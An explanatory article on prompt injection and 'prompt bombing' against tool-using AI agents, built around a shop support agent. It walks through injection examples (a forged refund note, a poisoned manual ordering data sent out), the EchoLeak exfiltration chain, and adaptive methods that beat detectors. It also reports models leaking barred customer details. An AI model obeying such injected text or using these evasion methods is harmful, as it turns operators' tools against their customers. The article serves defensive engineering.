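# Prompt injection and prompt bombing against tool-using AI agents: input validation and rate limiting as defences

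## Tool-using agents and the two kinds of attack

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and read what they return. A tool is a function that looks something up or changes something, such as a database search, a payment or an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and sort mail. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, which makes two kinds of attack possible. In prompt injection, someone writes text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In prompt bombing, someone crafts inputs that make the agent use up money, computing time or quotas. The standard defences are input validation, which checks data against rules before anything uses it, and rate limiting, which caps how much activity is allowed in a given period.

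### One ticket through the loop

The host is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and can refuse to run them. The model only turns text into more text. For each model call, the host sends the context, which consists of the standing instructions, the messages so far and everything the tools have returned. Providers measure this text in model tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and usually charge by the token.

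*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps. The agent receives its prompts and may fetch background documents. The model may reason about a plan, and then it generates a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. The tool runs, its output goes into the context, and the loop repeats from the document-fetching step.

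Take a shop whose support agent has five tools: read_ticket, search_documents, get_order, issue_refund and send_email. A customer opens a ticket to say that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and that she would like her £38 back. This is what enters the context, in order, besides the model's own tool calls:

| What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) and the list of tools | The shop's developer |
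| A message to handle the new ticket | The host, automatically |
| Return of read_ticket: the complaint | The customer |
| Return of search_documents: the refund policy and the kettle's manual | Shop staff; the kettle's manufacturer |
| Return of get_order: item, price, address, delivery note | The shop's database, but the customer typed the address and the note |
| Return of issue_refund: £38 paid | The payment system |
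| Return of send_email: message sent | The mail system |

People outside the shop wrote the complaint, the manual and part of the order record, all of which reach the model in the same stream as the developer's instructions before it produces the refund call. Wang and colleagues count the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, document collections as partially trusted and tool returns as untrusted. These labels can be rough, since the search_documents tool returns both the shop's own policy and a manufacturer's manual.

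### How a sentence becomes a tool call

Suppose the customer adds a paragraph to her ticket that is worded as a note from the shop's finance team and sets the refund for this order at £380. The model may then produce a call to issue_refund for £380. The call is well formed and comes from the shop's own agent, and it contains no record of which sentence in the context led to it.

An attacker could target the agent without contacting the shop, by adding a paragraph to the kettle's manual that tells whoever handles a complaint to email the customer's order history to a "warranty desk". The agent could send that email with its send_email tool.

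In direct injection, as usually defined, the attacker is the user, who types overrides into a chatbot. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates this to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In indirect injection, which emerged in 2023, the attacker targets the user by planting text in a web page, document or email that the application later retrieves. One poisoned document can then reach every user whose application retrieves it, with no further work by the attacker.

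The poisoned manual is a clear case of indirect injection. The ticket is less clear, because a customer writes it much as she would write a chat message. It counts as indirect here because the model receives it as the output of read_ticket. If she typed the same words to the same agent in a chat window, they would be a direct injection.

Whether a text is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Support tickets raise this difficulty every day, because a refund request is an instruction from an outsider that the shop wants its agent to act on without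 letting the outsider set the amount. Ignoring every instruction in a ticket would prevent this attack, but it would also leave the agent of little use.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A carelessly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, a database language, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command containing a placeholder and supply the visitor's text separately as a value. The database never interprets that value as a command, even if it contains SQL.

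In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know web security, because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. He notes that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the developer's rules and the customer's complaint. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, mark off the data, or run a detector over it. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

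Wang and colleagues describe the same gap in the model's context. The host puts separators between sections, but the model processes them all as one sequence. Injected text can therefore imitate trusted text and draw the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) away from the system prompt.

David C proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks. He argues that they should assume an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. He suggests that a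 language model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument rests on how current models work, and it would not apply to a future design with truly separate channels. David C therefore sees only "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Still, people who run large systems seem to plan on the same assumption. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from.

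Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but for a different reason. They argue that both attacks have the same root cause, a lack of separation between code and data, but differ mainly in their consequences. Damage from SQL injection mostly stays within the database, whereas an injected prompt can affect anything that the application's permissions and tools allow it to reach.

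The NCSC post repeats a simple design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, this would stop the agent from opening other customers' orders while it handles a customer's ticket. But a customer can't issue herself a refund either, so under a strict reading the agent would lose issue_refund just when it needs it. The shop can have its staff issue refunds again, or it can let the agent issue them and have the host enforce limits on each one.

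### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving related material from the organisation's mail, files and chats and adding it to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could extract data by sending a single email, and named the flaw EchoLeak. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed a patch in May, and Aim Labs published in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

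The primary account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In outline, the attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions in the email read as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not flag them.
2. The attacker made the email long and repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Retrieval systems often cut long texts into chunks and fetch those closest in meaning to the question, so more headings meant more questions that would bring the email in.
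3. The employee asked Copilot an ordinary question on one of these topics. Copilot retrieved the attacker's text, which now shared a context with internal material.
4. Following that text, the model put the most sensitive information in the context into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links and images, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
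5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft's page allowed images only from listed domains. A Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch other addresses on request, and through it the secret reached the attacker's server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker could also tell the model never to refer to the email, so the answer did not cite it as a source.

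Each safeguard had a gap: the classifier missed instructions that seemed to be addressed to a person, the link filter covered only some notations, and the list of domains included a service that forwarded requests. Ravia calls the core problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which is close to David C's confused deputy. In the shop, an attacker would not need the detour through images, because search_documents brings text in and send_email sends it out.

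The attack was only demonstrated, and Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's question-and-answer page *EchoLeak* attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and adds that organisations could set Copilot to disregard external emails. If that setting worked as described, a simple rule about sources would have stopped an email that a trained classifier let through, but Copilot would have been unable to help with any mail from outside the organisation.

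### Prompt bombing and its other names

An attacker can also hurt the shop without getting a false refund. He might send ten thousand short tickets overnight, or one ticket that lists three hundred order numbers and asks the agent to check each of them and reply in twelve languages. Either way, the shop pays for the model's work, its quotas with other services run down, and real customers wait. Prompt bombing here means using crafted inputs to make an agent use up resources, either through the number of inputs or through the work each one triggers.

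The name "prompt bombing" is not settled, and the main security catalogues list the threat under other names. One is "denial of wallet", a play on "denial of service", which is an attack that makes a system unavailable. A denial-of-wallet attack aims to run up the victim's bill. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls* applies the term to agents and lists expensive prompts, large documents and poorly throttled loops as causes. Such an attack can succeed without taking the service down, because a system that expands automatically to meet demand keeps running while the charges grow.

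The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses the term "unbounded consumption" for the weakness in a victim's system that denial-of-wallet attacks exploit. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. The consequences it lists include denial of wallet and model theft, in which someone collects enough of a model's answers to build a copy. Model theft falls outside prompt bombing.

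The closest match for agents is *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. It covers attackers who push an agent into expensive tool calls, for instance by having it summarise one text a thousand times, or into loops in which it keeps delegating tasks to itself. The entry is a branch of a wider one, *Cost Harvesting*, which also covers floods of simple queries and small numbers of very demanding ones. MITRE separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking, in which the attacker wants to use the victim's computers for his own work. A person who gets the shop's agent to do his homework is hijacking it, while one who only wants the shop to pay for useless work is harvesting costs.

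"Prompt bombing" also has an older meaning, unrelated to language models. Many companies ask staff to confirm each login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these prompts repeatedly until the account's owner loses patience and taps "approve". Agents that ask people to approve their actions can produce a similar flood of requests.

"Context bombing" is a defender's technique, though the term's meaning shifted within months. In July 2026, *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) used it for a short text that triggers an attacking agent's own safety training. The defender plants the text in a decoy, such as a fake password, and an agent that reads it often refuses to continue. Cox works for Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. In Tracebit's 152 test attacks on a cloud system, the share in which the agent gained full administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. *Prompt Injections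 for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that the technique works only against agents with such guardrails.

By October the company had extended the name to traps that waste an attacker's time and money. These are prompt bombs in the sense used here, set by the defender. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 test runs with seven models. With all nine kinds of trap in place, model spending per objective reached rose from $1.33 to $31.10 across the six models with complete cost records. Most of that 23-fold rise comes from agents reaching far fewer objectives, as the cost of a run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9. There were only about ten runs for each model and scenario, and the company that sells the traps measured the results. Still, the runs are some evidence that false documents and sham services can make an agent's work several times more expensive without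 the defender sending it any requests.

### Where the two attacks meet

The kettle's manual could be used for prompt bombing as easily as for theft. A line advising whoever handles a complaint to check every related product on the web before replying would make each kettle ticket more expensive. A limit on tickets per customer would not catch the extra work, because the attacker would send the shop nothing and the tickets would come from honest customers. MITRE names prompt injection as one way to cause agentic resource consumption. Its sample instructions include looking up the latest information online and translating a paragraph into fifty languages. Ordinary users ask for these things too, so a detector that looks for hostile wording would find little to flag.

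Either attack can happen without the other. Ten thousand tickets can exhaust a quota without changing the model's task, and one injected instruction can trigger a refund while using hardly any computing time. Researchers have given the overlap little attention so far. Of the 37 papers on injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, two concerned attacks on availability, while 30 concerned hijacked goals, altered actions and similar effects.

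Google found an example of the overlap on the open web. In April 2026 it reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. Google's researchers searched for known injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the candidates, and reviewed the results by hand. They found a page written to lure AI readers to a second page, which streams text without end.

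Most of the other injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or requests that agents stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files on the user's machine. Google judged their sophistication low and saw mostly individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute figure, so the growth may have started from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a crawl of public pages misses injections sent to private inboxes and support queues.

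Recorded incidents are also few. In August 2026 OWASP's contributors ranked prompt injection as the top risk for the third year running and moved unbounded consumption up from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have not yet found the effort worthwhile. Google leans towards the second explanation and expects this to change, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is reducing the effort attacks take.

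### Two defences, two questions

Input validation checks whether an input is acceptable. The host can apply it at two points in the loop. Before text reaches the model, the host can check its length, strip hidden characters or run a detector, which is a model or set of rules that labels text as a likely injection. Before a tool runs, the host can check the arguments of the call. For example, it can reject a £380 refund on a £38 order, whatever led the model to propose it. But the same check would allow a £38 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition, because the amount matches the order.

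Rate limiting caps how much may happen in a given period. The shop might accept five tickets a day from one customer and allow forty refunds an hour in all. A budget is a related cap on the total that one task may use, such as thirty tool calls for a ticket, and it does not refill however long the ticket stays open. These caps work without anyone judging individual cases, so a false refund early in the hour goes through like any other, and the forty-first refund has to wait even if the customer is honest.

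## Checking text before the model reads it

### Eight ways into the context

The obvious place for a filter is on the messages that users type, but in the shop this would protect almost nothing, because customers' tickets reach the model as tool returns. Text can enter an agent's context by at least eight paths:

| Path | Example in the shop | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | A question in the shop's chat window | Any customer |
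| Web page | A product page that the agent looks up | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a review there |
| File | The kettle's manual, or a PDF attached to a ticket | The manufacturer, or the customer |
| Email | A reply to the agent's message | Anyone who has the address |
| Tool return | An order record with a delivery note | The customer, through the order form |
| Tool description | The text that tells the model what a courier's tracking tool does | The courier, if it supplies the tool |
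| Memory | A note the agent saved about a customer last month | Whoever wrote the text the agent was reading then |
| Message from another agent | A summary from an agent that reads returns forms | Whoever filled in the forms |

Web pages, files and emails usually arrive as tool returns too, but different people can write to each. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the program. An outside company may supply a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. That company writes the tool's description and can change it later, and the host sends the description to the model with every call. The shop can store the version its developers approved and have the host refuse any other. The agent may also save a sentence from a ticket to memory and read it back weeks later, when nothing shows that a customer wrote it.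 A text's origin can also get lost when one agent summarises it for another.

To measure how much these paths matter, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents and attacked it in fourteen ways, with 50 texts each. Three of the fourteen came through the user's input and succeeded in 19% of attempts. Attacks through tool outputs, which included poisoned documents and tool descriptions, succeeded in 43%, and attacks through messages between agents in 31%. These rates are out of date because the models were from 2024, and the researchers reported the worst of three results. The gap between user input and tool outputs is more informative, since a filter on user messages would cover only the path where attacks worked least often.

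All eight paths go through the step in the host's code that adds text to the context, so a check there covers them all, as well as any tool that developers connect later. The host can also label each text with its source at this step and apply stricter rules to a delivery note than to the shop's own refund policy. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar arrangement for its browser agent, in which classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the context.

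### Cleaning the text with ordinary code

Some checks need no judgement about meaning. Their order matters, because each one changes the text that the next one inspects.

The host first caps the size of the raw text, before processing it further. A limit of 5,000 characters leaves room for a long complaint but not for a long, repetitive email like the one in EchoLeak. A cap also prevents what Paul and Nandy call context window pollution, where a very long message pushes the standing instructions out of the text the model can take in, and it limits how much one tool return can add to the bill. Refusing an oversized text is usually safer than shortening it, since shortening may remove the order number and keep an attacker's opening sentence. No reasonable cap would stop the false £380 refund note, which fits in a sentence or two.

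The next step is to decode the text. An attacker can write an instruction in Base64, a code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can often read Base64 unaided, so a filter that inspects only the encoded string may pass an instruction that the model then follows. Wang and colleagues found four attack papers that use such encodings or unusual file layouts to get past filters that look for meaning. The host can decode what it recognises, up to a fixed number of layers, and then measure the size again, because a small compressed file can become very large when expanded. The host can also reject encoded text in fields that have no reason to contain it, such as a delivery note.

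Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has separate characters for variants of the same letter, such as full-width and mathematical bold. Normalisation replaces these variants with the plain letter, so a rule that searches for "refund" also finds it in full-width type. The form usually used for this, NFKC, can lengthen a text (one Arabic character becomes eighteen), which is another reason to measure the size again afterwards. NFKC does not merge lookalike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The host needs a separate list of lookalikes to catch these, or a rule that flags words mixing two alphabets.

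Then the host removes invisible characters. Zero-width characters can split a word so that a search misses it. Unicode also has "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin alphabet and that most screens do not display, so a ticket can contain a sentence that the model can read but staff cannot see. Removing every invisible character would damage some legitimate text, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and the Scottish flag emoji uses tags. A shop with customers in many languages would remove the tags and keep the joining characters in the scripts that need them.

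These steps don't catch all hidden text. Anthropic gives the example of an email with instructions in white text, where the characters are ordinary and only the colour hides them. To catch that, the host has to work out what a person would see on the screen and keep only that. Checks on characters also miss text inside images. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 27 of 37 attack papers described injections meant to be hard to notice, but only three of these used encoding and three used images. The others buried the injection in surrounding material or used automated search to find wording that does not look like an instruction, and cleaning does little against either method.

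Parsing removes more, because the host sorts each tool return into the fields it expects and checks each value. An order number has to be four digits, a price has to be a number, and a category has to come from a list. A four-digit number is too short to hold an instruction. The host also drops any unexpected field, which blocks an attack that adds a field of instructions to a tool's output. This attack succeeded in 38% of Paul and Nandy's attempts. Parsing does little to protect fields that have to hold free text, such as the complaint.

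The last mechanical step is to discard fields the task does not need. To decide on a refund, the agent needs the item, the price and the delivery date. It does not need the address or the delivery note, both of which the customer typed. If the model never receives the note, the wording cannot influence it, and no detector has to judge the note. But if a customer complains that the courier ignored her note, the agent does need it. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress this kind of material, but fail on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. The shop could have the host pass the note to the model only for tickets in the category "delivery problem".

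### Marking what outsiders wrote

The complaint and the manual are still free text that the model has to read. The host can wrap them in markers and add a standing instruction to treat everything between the markers as information only. The marker should be a random string, new for each run, because an attacker who knew it could close the marked passage early and add text that appears to come from the developer.

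Two published methods of this kind are spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outsider's text to keep the model on task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. As few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded. When the attacks came from a program that kept revising them, more than 95% succeeded against each method. One technique that worked was to present the malicious action as a step the user's task required, since repeating the request does not help if the model treats that step as part of the task.

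Markers are still worth using because they add almost no overhead and cannot block a legitimate ticket. But they are only extra text that may influence the model, and the host does not use them to enforce any restrictions.

### What a detector does

A detector is usually a small language model fine-tuned to tell injections from ordinary prompts and documents. Its developers label examples of both and train the model to score each text between 0 and 1, with high scores for injections and low scores for the rest. If a score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 by default, the host drops the text, stops the task or asks a person. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that a ticket is an attack, because attacks probably made up a far larger share of the training data than of the shop's mail.

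*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors whose input limits range from 512 to 2,048 tokens. With their documented settings, most ignore any text beyond the limit, so an injection on page five of a manual would go unchecked. The host can split the text into overlapping pieces and use the highest score, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. To choose a threshold, the shop can collect several thousand past tool returns that it believes are clean, score them, and find the value that only 1% of them exceed. It can then plant known injections in copies of the same returns and count how many score above that value. This gives a detection rate at a known false-alarm rate, which is more useful than the "accuracy" advertised for many detectors.

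### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a larger company's agents read 100,000 texts a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

- Attacks flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless texts flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real attacks: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to review about 1,000 alarms a day to find nine or ten attacks, which would take about 34 hours at two minutes per alarm. When attacks are this rare, whether the detector is usable depends on its false-alarm rate. A perfect detection rate would catch only one more attack every two days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms a day and raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to about 9%.

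If the host blocks flagged texts automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but false alarms interrupt honest customers' tickets. The kettle ticket involves five tool returns. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless returns and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 5% of such tickets from honest customers.

Many detectors have false alarm rates well above 1% on the text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. These outputs contained no attacks, so every alarm on them was false. He then planted published attack texts, using product names in τ-bench because an outside seller could write them. The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, including on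 BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | False alarms at default threshold (AgentDojo) | Honest tasks blocked (AgentDojo) | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
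| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. A company choosing a detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Liu traces this to training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those sentences no more often than ones that weren't in its training set (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs' training set has injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no text in it from any of the three benchmarks. A detector seems to work on inputs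 with the same form as its training inputs, regardless of the attack's wording.

For the shop, this means testing candidate detectors on its own tool returns. False alarm rates are easier to predict than detection rates, because detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark mostly did so on the other, while their ranking by attacks caught changed a good deal. Parsing also helps. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it caught about as many attacks. Even with this change, it caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

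Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool output. These models detected between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors, and they take much more computing time per text.

Detectors often miss the injections in BIPIA that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. Excluding PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, the best detector caught 39% of these and most caught under 20%. A prompt-bombing instruction to translate a paragraph into fifty languages is the same kind of request, so a shop can't expect a detector to protect its budget.

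Paul and Nandy tested a checker, placed between agents, that enforced expected fields and length limits and ran a small classifier to detect attacks. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, with 2.3% false alarms and a delay of 12 milliseconds per message. The success rate of attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%, although the checker covered those messages too, and Paul and Nandy do not explain why. They prepared their attack texts in advance and refined them to target the system prompts, not the checker.

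### Results with safeguards on and off

The most important measure is how often the agent does what the attacker wants, which depends partly on the model. Anthropic publishes results with and without its detectors, so the effects of the model and the detectors can be roughly separated. In the November 2025 test of its Chrome extension, an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. With no safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first release lowered this only to 7.6%. Improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%, though Anthropic calls a rate of 1% a "meaningful risk". Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the way the system steers the model after a detection, so better detection may explain only part of the gain.

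Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, isolates the input detectors more cleanly. Anthropic calls them probes, and they inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the "computer use" tests, the model operates a graphical screen. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

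| Test and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
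| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding, the probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on the two Opus models. They had much less effect on Opus 4.8 in computer use and almost none on Mythos 5, where the rise from 8 to 11 broken scenarios is probably due to chance. Opus 5 without safeguards resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 with them in both kinds of test, so a team still running an older model might gain more from upgrading it than from adding probes.

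The coding figures may overstate how well the probes work, because Shade had been trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models. An attacker who trained against Opus 5 and its probes together might do better.

In a browser test by Anthropic, professional attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and none did with what Anthropic calls auto mode. Auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so this result does not show how well checking text works by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

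Few such comparisons exist for other companies' models. The technology site VentureBeat compared system cards and noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in only one setting, with attacks that OpenAI already knew.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a group with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting and sandwiching, against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

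The main method was an automated search that used feedback to improve its attacks. In each round, a program generated attack texts, tried them against the defended system, scored the results and built new versions from the best. Against detectors, the program also received the detector's score and verdict, which showed when a rewording had brought the text closer to passing. Attack success rose above 90% against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and reached 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it readily flags harmless text. In Liu's replay, these false alarms would have blocked about 60% of legitimate tasks on AgentDojo and 21% on τ-bench.

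The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69%. Many of the successful texts contained nothing openly hostile and read like company policy or a routine processing note. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag real policies and notes. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in a similar way, by addressing a human reader.

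Two of the twelve defences looked for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text. The researchers got past this defence by redefining the task instead of replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the tool output must have caused them. The search program got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. With that information, the program found attacks that stayed inactive when the agent was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

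Newer detectors have had few tests this demanding. Liu used only fixed attacks and describes his detection rates as upper bounds, so even Horizon-Labs' 100% on τ-bench is weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines detectors that read a model's internal signals instead of the text. Its 2,000 attacks per model include some that were adaptively strengthened, but only 53 strengthened attacks replaced earlier failures for one model and 234 for the other, and the attacker never saw the detectors' scores. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) comes closer to the method of Nasr and colleagues. It starts with an injection found on a web page. If that fails, one program uses the agent's behaviour to work out why, and another rewrites the injection before the next attempt.

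### When an imperfect filter raises the attacker's cost

Defenders of detectors can reply that few real attackers work like this. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and chose not to study how hard each defence was to break, so their results do not rule out that a filter makes attacks harder. They accept that detectors block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, the kind that made up most of what Google found on the open web. Anthropic says that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be discovered.

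This reply is weaker when attackers can practise on their own copy of the detector. Anyone can download most of the detectors in Liu's comparison and test a text against them thousands of times, seeing exact scores without alerting a victim. If a shop uses one of these detectors unchanged, attackers can refine their text on an identical copy before sending it. A private detector reveals less, provided the host never shows the score or the reason for a refusal.

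Failed attempts also have to have consequences for the attacker. A customer whose tickets keep triggering the detector can lose her account, if the host records the alarms and someone acts on them. The author of a poisoned manual has no account to lose and may never learn which shops refused it. The same paragraph also reaches every agent that reads the manual, so a week's work on it may be worthwhile even if each shop is a small target.

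In Opus 5's coding results, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with any successful attempt fell from 13 to 4. Within the scenarios that Shade could break, the success rate per attempt barely changed, at about 1.7% without probes and 1.8% with them. The counts are small, but they suggest that the probes closed some openings completely and left the others about as easy to exploit as before. An attacker who finds an open one may need no more attempts than without probes, even though the overall average implies about three times as many.

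Attackers also have more reason to persist when they have more to gain. Spending days searching for a text that gets past the filter would hardly be worthwhile for one £380 refund, but it would be for control of a tool that can email out the whole customer database. For a tool like that, the shop should assume that some text will eventually get through.

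## Checking tool calls before they run

An injected instruction that gets past the filters on incoming text usually needs a tool call to do damage, and the host can inspect that call before running it. Calls are much easier to check than prose. An attacker can word a demand for money in many ways in a ticket, but in the call it becomes a number in the "amount" field, so a rule that refuses amounts above £250 applies regardless of the wording. Developers also know in advance which arguments a tool takes and what it does with them.

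The shop's refund tool is `issue_refund(order, amount, account)`. For the cracked kettle, the correct call is `issue_refund(4417, 38, 7720)`, where 7720 identifies the card used to pay for it.

The host has to enforce the rules, because a model can fail to follow a rule in its system prompt. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, giving each a customer profile and asking for a tool call to prepare a product offer. In 90 sessions, the instructions barred the models from passing on certain details, such as age and income, while planted requests for those details varied in force. The models included protected details in the call in 40 of these sessions. With the strictest wording, they still did so in 8 of 30.

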